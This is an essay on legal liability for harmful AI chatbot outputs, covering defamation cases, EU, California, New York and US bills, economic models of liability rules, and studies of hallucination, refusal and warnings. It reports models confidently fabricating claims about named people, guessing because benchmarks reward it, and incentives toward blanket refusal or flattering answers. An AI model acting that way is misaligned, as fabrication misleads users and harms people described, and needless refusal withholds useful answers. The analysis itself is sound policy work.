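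Justice Powell, writing for three justices, weighed the builder's interest in its reputation against the value of the speech. He thought the First Amendment gives its strongest protection to speech on public affairs, because people need it to govern themselves. A report to five subscribers who had agreed not to pass it on added nothing to public debate. He also thought that lawsuits were unlikely to stop a firm that reports for profit, and that the market gives such a firm "a powerful incentive" to be accurate. In a footnote he cited a comparison of Boise, Idaho, where credit bureaus had no qualified privilege, with Spokane, Washington, where they did. The comparison suggested that credit reporting does well enough without the privilege.

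Powell's point about the market is the weak part of his argument. Subscribers may leave a firm that sends them false reports, but Greenmoss was not a subscriber, and market pressure had not led anyone to call it before the report went out.

A chatbot's answer to one employer about Marsh looks more like the Greenmoss report than a newspaper column, so Marsh could ask for presumed damages without proving actual malice. The comparison is imperfect because chatbot users usually have not promised to keep answers confidential. Powell also stressed that the content, form and context of each report decide how much protection it gets, so a false claim that someone had a role in the Capitol riot would concern a public matter even if only one person read it. The ruling was about damages and did not decide whether someone in the builder's position must still prove negligence.

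Justice White, who agreed with the result, pointed out that when a plaintiff loses because they cannot prove actual malice, often no court ever announces that the statement was false, so "the lie will stand". He saw nothing in the Constitution to prevent a court from declaring a statement false without awarding damages. The dispute procedure in the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people seek a correction without a lawsuit, though only in the bureau's file.

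*Greenmoss* also helps explain why the Act has survived. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit relied on *Greenmoss* to reject a First Amendment challenge to the Act's limits on selling consumer data. Congress would have more trouble imposing similar duties on chatbot output about a senator.

### A similar law for AI, and the objections

Andrews wants Congress to copy the Act for AI. Companies would have to trace their information to its sources and reinvestigate when someone disputed an output, and they would be liable without proof of malice. He argues that responsibility should fall on whoever can verify a claim. Congress moved in that direction in 1996 by extending duties to the banks and other "furnishers" that send data to the bureaus, because many errors began with them. Andrews thinks licensed news archives, academic publishers and medical databases could serve as furnishers for AI. He acknowledges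 that text scraped from the web has no accountable source, and would make the company that built the model responsible for it by default.

He also reports that the credit bureaus adapted without the disruption critics predicted. Much of what they gave up was unverifiable gossip about people's character, collected from neighbours and employers. An AI developer could not give up scraped text as easily, because a model learns to write from it.

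The most obvious objection is scale. Credit bureaus receive entries from known lenders in a standard form, with details such as the amount, the date and whether the person paid. People can ask a chatbot about anyone, and no company could research every answer. But the Act requires only reasonable procedures, and a legislature could limit the duty to serious claims about identifiable people, such as claims about convictions and professional misconduct, which developers can already test for.

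Free-form text is harder to handle. If a chatbot writes that Marsh "left his last job under something of a cloud", he has no entry to dispute and would struggle to prove the sentence false. The bureaus solved this by dropping such remarks. A developer could train a model to avoid hints about named people, but users would sometimes lose accurate and useful answers, such as a warning about a builder with a long history of complaints.

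A language model also has no fixed file to correct because, as Quinn Emanuel explains, it generates text by predicting the next word and does not retrieve a stored record. A bureau can delete a line from a file, but when Mark Walters repeated the prompts that had produced the embezzlement story, the story did not reappear. The right to see one's file would be awkward too, because the nearest equivalent is a record of what the chatbot has told other people in private conversations. Greenmoss wanted the names of five subscribers, and a developer that answered the same request would reveal who had asked about whom.

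These objections are strongest when a model answers from its training. They are weaker for a search summary such as Google's about Wolf River, because the developer can check the summary against its sources, and a duty to do so would be close to what credit bureaus do.

Companies may adopt some of this without a statute because ignoring a complaint is already risky. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises them to set up a fast process for investigating and correcting false outputs, which would give Starbuck something like the right to dispute a file.

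### What newer laws rule out

Credit bureaus faced a statute written for their industry, whereas most software companies have relied on contracts to limit their liability. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that these companies sell software "as-is" and disclaim all liability in terms that users cannot negotiate. Lawmakers have begun to limit such terms for software and AI, but none of the measures in this table prohibits a company from calling an output an opinion.

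| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it defeat an opinion label? | Would it defeat an accuracy warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | In force, for credit bureaus and similar firms | Yes, for a fact that can be checked | Yes, if the firm's procedures were unreasonable |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Covers products first supplied after December 8 | No | No, but the warning is only one factor |
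| California's AB 316 | In force since January 1 | No | No |
| New York's bill on professional advice | Not passed | In effect yes | In effect yes |
| AI LEAD Act | In a Senate committee | No | Partly |

#### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes furthest in restricting contract terms that disclaim liability. Member states must write it into their own laws, and it covers products that companies first supply after December 8, 2026. Under Article 4, a product includes software, even if users pay nothing for it. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but it has no exception for AI. Hyperdimensional writes that the European reforms leave out AI systems, but that seems to refer to a separate proposal on AI liability that the European Commission abandoned.

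Article 15 prevents a company from limiting or excluding its liability to an injured person by contract. OpenAI relied on its at-your-own-risk terms against Adam Raine's parents, and under the new rules those terms would be useless against a European family with the same claim. But Article 6 confines the right to compensation to certain kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
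- damage to property, other than the product itself and property people use only for work
- loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work

A person whose AI agent deleted family photographs could therefore claim, but a business that lost its customer records could not. Moffatt, who lost only money, and MacIsaac, who complained about harm to his reputation, could not claim either. They would have to rely on national law.

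A warning still matters under the Directive. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and under Article 7 courts must consider all the circumstances, including labelling and instructions. A prominent notice not to change a dose without seeing a doctor might lower the level of safety that users are entitled to expect. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, so the notice should protect the company less if the company knows that people ignore it. If the injured person was partly at fault, the court can reduce the compensation.

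The Directive has no test of whether an output was fact or opinion, but developers can make the related argument that outputs are information. Under one of the Directive's recitals, AI developers count as manufacturers, but information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice drew this line in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product.

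A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong dosing schedule is also just information. The injured user would answer that the software composed the schedule, so the software failed, whereas the newspaper's paper and ink worked. The user's answer seems better to me when the model calculates a result for one person, but courts have not yet ruled on the question.

The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant documents. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant shows that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the harm, a court must presume it. A person injured by a chatbot has no equivalent of S&P's 15% volatility figure, which the Australian councils could use as evidence. A company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could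 have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove for hallucination, since companies warn about it under every answer.

#### California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada came close to making this argument when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own answers. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

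The law is narrow. The legislature expressly preserved every other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. OpenAI can therefore still argue in the California suits that its warnings were adequate, that the output was protected speech, or that the user was partly to blame. The line may be hard to apply, because a developer cannot argue that the model acted on its own but can offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and both arguments will often rely on the same engineer's testimony.

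#### New York

The New York bill was originally much broader. The original text, on the New York State Senate's page for *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have barred companies from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, or any medical or psychological advice. A company could not have escaped liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, injured people could have sued for their actual losses.

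Business groups objected to the rule on disclaimers. In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), the Business Council complained that an operator could be liable even if its chatbot told users plainly that it was an AI and not a doctor, and never claimed any credentials. The council wanted the law to cover only systems that present themselves as licensed professionals.

A May 2026 version of the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 6545-B* (2025) would forbid operators to let a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would be unlawful for a person. Operators would have to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, but could not rely on that notice to avoid liability. The attorney general would enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and it has no provision for users to sue. Developers that only license their technology to an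 operator would be exempt.

The drafters did not mention opinion labels or accuracy warnings, and neither would help an operator much. A lawyer's advice is already an opinion, so calling it one does not remove the need for a licence. An accuracy warning has little to do with the offence, because a person who poses as a lawyer commits it even if the advice is correct.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, 2026. Unless both houses pass it before the two-year session ends this month, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Associated Press's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that New York enacted restrictions on companion chatbots in October, but that they protect children and do not cover professional advice.

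#### Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would cover far more kinds of harm than the European rules, including "financial or reputational injury". A plaintiff could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

An accuracy warning would protect a developer only against the claim about warnings, and only if it told an ordinary user enough about the foreseeable risks and how to use the product safely. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may not do that for someone asking about a criminal record. Developers would not have to warn about obvious risks, though courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. The rule on broken promises covers positive statements about a product, so users might be able to enforce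 OpenAI's claim about GPT-5's lower error rate as a promise.

The bill would also make terms unenforceable if they waive rights, dictate where or how a user can sue, or unreasonably limit liability. Under it, Microsoft could not have used its terms to send Jeffery Battle to arbitration. Hyperdimensional argues instead that traditional contracts are the best way for a company and its customer to divide foreseeable risks. It proposes that AI systems negotiate these contracts case by case, with guaranteed compensation for customers and a shield against lawsuits for developers. This could work for a business with a lawyer, but as one reader commented under the essay, it leaves open what happens to injured people who have no contract with the developer.

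An opinion label could still matter in court, because a statute cannot override the First Amendment. The bill's sponsors included a finding that it sets liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", but judges would decide for themselves whether that is true, as they would with Congress's description of rating agencies in the Dodd-Frank Act.

The bill would also require a court to dismiss the deployer if the developer was before the court and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. In Europe, by contrast, a company that puts its own name on the product counts as its manufacturer. If the developer was insolvent, the American deployer could have to pay in its place, which would matter after a bankruptcy like Character.AI's. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary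 Committee.

Members of Congress have also put forward a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An opinion label would be irrelevant in those cases, as it is whenever an agent acts, and an accuracy warning would probably fail too, since the third party never saw it. But the draft's liability rule, as reported, covers models' actions, so someone whom a chatbot merely described as a criminal might have no claim under it.

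## How each liability rule rewards or discourages accuracy

A developer deciding how much to spend on accuracy will consider what its mistakes will cost, which depends on the liability rule. Courts and legislatures have used several rules, which are easier to compare using hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a year about named people, like the one about Colin Marsh's conviction. The developer earns $1 on each. Users value each answer at $3, counting the $1 that goes to the developer, so the answers are worth $3 million in all. False answers cause $2 million of harm to the people they describe, and $400,000 of that $2 million comes after somebody has complained to the developer about the same false statement. The developer could check every answer against reliable sources before the user sees it, which would cost $500,000 and halve the harm.

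Counting everyone's gains and losses, the best outcome is for the developer to check its answers and provide them. The answers are worth $3 million, checking costs $500,000 and $1 million of harm remains, which leaves a net gain of $1.5 million. The net gain is $1 million if the developer answers without checking and zero if it refuses to answer.

### One developer under five rules

| Rule | Profit without checking | Profit with checking | What the developer does | Net gain to everyone |
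|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion immunity | $1 million | $500,000 | Answers without checking | $1 million |
| A warning suffices | $1 million | $500,000 | Adds a warning, answers without checking | $1 million |
| Liability only after notice | $600,000 | $300,000 | Answers without checking, may fix reported errors | $1 million, or more with fixes |
| Negligence | Loses $1 million | $500,000 | Checks and answers | $1.5 million |
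| Strict liability | Loses $1 million | Loses $500,000 | Stops answering | Zero |

Under opinion immunity, roughly the protection Moody's had against the Jefferson County school district, the developer pays for none of the harm its outputs cause. Checking them for accuracy would halve its profit without reducing its liability.

A rule that any warning is enough to avoid liability gives the same result, as long as the notice costs nothing and changes nobody's behaviour. If the notice led one reader in ten to check a false claim before acting on it, the harm would fall by $200,000 at almost no cost. So the case for this rule depends heavily on whether people heed warnings.

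If the developer is liable only after notice, as Starbuck argues Google is, it owes $400,000 when it does nothing. Checking would cut that to $200,000 but cost $500,000, so the developer would not check. It would save money by removing the errors people report if that cost less than $400,000. If removal cost $100,000 and always worked, the developer would keep $900,000 and the net gain would rise to $1.3 million. The other $1.6 million of harm would remain, because it happens before anybody complains.

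Under negligence, American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, an approach that Judge Learned Hand made famous in 1947. Checking costs $500,000 and prevents $1 million of harm, so a developer that skips it is careless and owes $2 million in damages. The developer therefore checks and owes nothing, but the people harmed by the remaining errors get no compensation.

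Strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm, however careful it was. Checking and the remaining harm together cost $1.5 million, but the answers bring in only $1 million. The developer loses money whether or not it checks, so it stops providing answers, and users lose answers worth twice what they cost. This happens because the developer bears all of the harm but collects only a third of the benefit.

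### When victims don't sue

The example assumes that the developer knows these figures, cares only about money, and can't change its price. It also assumes that courts make no mistakes, lawsuits are free, and everyone harmed by a false answer sues and recovers exactly what they lost.

The result for strict liability depends on the fixed price. If the developer could charge $2, it would check, answer, compensate every victim and still keep $500,000. Victims would be better off than under negligence, and the total benefit to everyone would be the same. A company selling a specialised tool to banks could probably raise its price like this, but the provider of a free chatbot would find it harder.

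The least realistic assumption is that everyone sues. Marsh may never find out why he didn't get the job. Suppose that only a fifth of the harm leads to a successful claim. Under strict liability, the developer would then pay $400,000 if it didn't check, or $700,000 if it did ($200,000 in damages plus the $500,000 cost of checking). It would answer without checking, as it does under the notice rule. Negligence wouldn't make it check either, because the $400,000 in damages is less than the cost of checking. With these numbers, negligence makes the developer check only if more than a quarter of the harm leads to successful claims. So a rule that helps people discover what a company has said about them, such as the right to see a credit file, may do as much for accuracy as a stricter standard of care.

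Negligence also requires a plaintiff to show that the carelessness caused the particular answer that harmed them. Checking only halves the harm in this example, which isn't enough to show that it would probably have prevented any one plaintiff's harm. If courts applied the requirement strictly, every claim would fail and the developer would be as safe as if it had immunity. A plaintiff can meet the requirement if an expert can run the missing check on the answer itself, for example by comparing Wolf River's summary with its four sources. This is harder if the missing precaution is better training.

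### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

Credit rating agencies provide real-world evidence because Congress raised their legal risk on a known date. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied 26,625 rating announcements on American corporate bonds, 18,606 from before the Act passed in July 2010 and 8,019 from between then and May 2012. The agencies had avoided expert liability by refusing the consent it requires, so the study mostly measures the effect of easier fraud suits and a stronger SEC.

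They tested two predictions. If the threat of penalties made the agencies more careful, ratings should have become more accurate and investors should have reacted more strongly to rating changes. The agencies might instead have protected themselves by giving everyone lower ratings, in which case investors would learn less from a downgrade.

The evidence fit the second prediction better. Average ratings rose after the Act because the economy was recovering, so Dimitrov and colleagues compared companies with similar finances. Among comparable companies, the odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65% after it. Share prices fell by 2.46% before and 1.25% after, although that difference was only weakly significant. Investors reacted to upgrades about as much as before.

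They also report that the odds of a "false warning" were 1.84 times higher, but this is weaker evidence than the price reactions. They counted a false warning whenever a bond with a junk rating did not default within a year. Most junk bonds don't default within a year, and an agency that rates a bond BB+ isn't predicting that it will, so the measure comes close to counting junk ratings a second time. They got similar results with a two-year period and a lower grade, which only partly answers the objection. No investment-grade bond in their sample defaulted within a year, so there were no missed defaults for the Act to reduce.

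The study excludes the mortgage products that had caused most of the trouble, and it cautions that its findings may not apply to them. Ratings of those products were the hardest for investors to check, and may have been where the threat of a lawsuit was most needed.

More liability can make ratings less useful because, as Dimitrov and colleagues point out, the penalties are one-sided. Investors sue when a highly rated bond defaults, but nobody sues because a company with a junk rating paid its debts. An analyst who is unsure therefore has a reason to choose the lower grade.

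This also costs borrowers money. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar unrated companies. They suggest that the low-rated companies feared a further downgrade.

Other research is more favourable to regulation. *The Game Changer* (2021) looks at companies whose ratings from Moody's and S&P fell near the line between investment grade and junk. These companies could pay for a third rating, usually from Fitch, in the hope of being classed as investment grade. After Dodd-Frank, they did this less often, and the third rating had a much weaker effect on their borrowing costs. So the reforms may have made it harder to shop for a good rating, even if they made individual downgrades less informative.

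Dimitrov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cheng and Neamtiu, who found that the agencies' ratings became more accurate and their downgrades more timely after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That Act required the SEC to study the agencies but did not make them easier to sue. Perhaps the agencies improved because they worried about what regulators might do next.

### Reputation and who pays

The rating agencies might have become stricter after 2008 even without a new law, because the crisis had embarrassed them. To test this, Dimitrov and colleagues changed the reform's starting date from the first bill to the Act's passage a year later, in July 2010. The effect on ratings in the industries where Fitch was weakest more than doubled. This is what one would expect if the agencies were responding to the law, but the same pattern would appear if they were gradually getting stricter for other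 reasons.

They also looked at the 2001 recession. Ratings became stricter after it too, but the change wasn't related to how much competition the agencies faced, and share prices reacted to downgrades as before. This comparison is a useful check, though the agencies took far less blame for that recession.

Moody's and S&P had more future profit to protect in industries where Fitch, their main rival, had little business. In the quarter of industries where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a junk rating were 2.27 times higher after the Act. Elsewhere, ratings did not change significantly.

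This result weakens the case that liability corrects inflated ratings. Borrowers paid for ratings both before and after the Act, and a borrower that dislikes its grade can more easily threaten to leave in industries where Fitch is a serious alternative. Earlier research had found that ratings were most generous in those industries, so a law that made ratings more accurate should have lowered them most there. Instead, the agencies seem to have become stricter where they had less reason to fear losing clients.

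AI companies have a different conflict of interest. Marsh doesn't pay for an answer about himself, so the developer has no commercial reason to flatter him. The employer is the customer and wants an accurate answer, but often can't tell whether it got one. If employers could easily compare error rates, developers would have a reason to check their chatbots' answers even with complete immunity. Without that comparison, a chatbot that answers everything confidently may seem more useful than one that often answers "I don't know".

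The penalties are still one-sided, though. Marsh can sue if a chatbot falsely tells the employer that Marsh is a criminal. But if it falsely says that a convicted embezzler has a clean record, the embezzler won't complain, and the employer will have to explain why they ignored the accuracy warning. A developer worried about defamation can therefore protect itself by making its model say something pleasant about everyone, or nothing at all.

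### Guessing and refusing

Refusal is often the right response when a model doesn't know. Suppose that under strict liability a developer earns $1 for each answer and must pay $100 for each false one. It should answer only if the model is at least 99% likely to be right. But if the full value of an answer is $3, it is worth giving when the model is more than about 97% likely to be right, so strict liability discourages some worthwhile answers. With immunity, the developer has no reason to refuse, however unsure the model is.

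The tests developers use to compare models have for years given them an incentive close to the one immunity would create. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model always does at least as well by guessing. Nine of the ten well-known tests reviewed in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but a grader following its scale might still have scored a fair answer containing a made-up claim above an admission of ignorance.

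"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. At exactly 90% confidence, the model can expect to gain 0.9 points and lose 0.9, so guessing improves its expected score only above that level. Damages work in much the same way, except that nobody tells the developer beforehand how much a wrong answer will cost.

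They also explain why private people are especially exposed to errors. A model learns general patterns such as spelling from countless examples, but those patterns don't reveal a stranger's birthday. Their mathematics implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then before any further training, a model that always answers will get at least about a fifth of such birthdays wrong. The same problem affects facts about someone like Marsh, whom few web pages mention.

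Most of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming tests that the whole industry uses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second cause that developers control more directly. Developers train models partly on the preferences of human raters, who often favor fluent, confident answers over hedged ones.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows how much a developer can reduce errors. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model therefore made about two thirds fewer errors, while its share of correct answers fell by only two percentage points. SimpleQA is a hard test, and on easier questions a cautious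 model would probably give up more correct answers for each error it avoided. Still, a model can decline many questions and lose few correct answers if it mostly declines those it would have got wrong.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures guessing more directly with its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. When the test launched, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to make something up than to answer a difficult question correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

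The rate has since fallen for at least one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

So a developer can reduce guessing a great deal without making its model less accurate. That could matter in a negligence case, because Walters lost partly because he lacked evidence about what a careful developer would have done. If a rival's model still guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer, a plaintiff could ask why the rival didn't do what OpenAI did. The rival could fairly reply that the rate doesn't account for how much each model knows. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses on half of the rest makes 10 false statements, while one that gets 20 right and guesses on a quarter of the rest makes 20.

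Refusal also makes more sense for some subjects than for others. Suppose that, in the example of the million answers, a tenth of the questions, those about crimes and misconduct, cause nine tenths of the harm. Those 100,000 answers are worth $300,000 and do $1.8 million of harm, or $900,000 with checking, so it would be better not to give them. Under strict liability the developer refuses those questions and answers the rest, for a net gain of $2.5 million. Under negligence it checks those answers for $50,000 and still gives them, because a careful developer is not liable for the errors that remain, and the net gain is only $1.85 million. So strict liability, the worst of the five rules for users in the original example, can produce a larger net gain than negligence when the developer can refuse selectively. A court could get the same result under negligence by holding that a careful developer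 would not answer such questions at all.

Some answers are worth far more than the $3 assumed here. A true warning that a builder has twice been convicted of fraud could protect a customer's savings, but the customer never gets it if the model refuses. Customers harmed this way are unlikely to sue, so the developer will not learn from damages that it has become too cautious.

### Whether warnings change what people do

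Courts that give weight to a warning assume that readers do too. Researchers have begun to test this assumption, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the results. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, because a person can do any one of these without the others.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. When medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses in an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to whether they took its advice. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. The second result is more troubling for defamation,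 because an employer could distrust chatbots and still believe that Marsh stole money.

More specific help worked better. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies. Telling them where a system tends to fail also made them better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. Explanations without sources could make people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. That is a problem for the legal rule that protects an opinion if its author discloses the reasons for it.

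Few experiments have involved chatbots that real organisations offer to the public, and most measured only whether people relied on the answer. The tasks included choosing a car and solving quiz questions, which may not show how people react to an accusation against someone they are thinking of hiring. Defendants can also argue that the legal standard is a reasonable reader, who might be more careful than the average participant in an experiment. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of finance and medicine, raises the possibility that people stop noticing repeated warnings, or take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

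A hedge in the answer itself should be more useful, because it can tell the reader which answers to doubt, but models don't yet hedge reliably enough for this. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. The study also included questions that left out something essential, much like asking about a John Smith without saying which one. Of 471 answers that models attempted to such questions, only 27 mentioned the missing context or said what they had assumed. A model that answers this way can attribute one person's criminal record to another.

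Models have also become less likely to volunteer a disclaimer when answering medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that disclaimed medical expertise. The share fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

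The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They reached the models through the developer interface, so they would not have seen any notice on a chatbot's website. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. They couldn't tell why the disclaimers disappeared, but among models that read medical images, the more accurate ones tended to include fewer disclaimers.

A developer may have good reasons to drop a disclaimer from its answers if nobody reads it, but the legal incentives also favor dropping it. A general notice under the text box costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt anyone, while a caution inside an answer takes up space and may put users off. If courts accept the general notice as enough, the developer has less reason to work out which answers need a specific caution.
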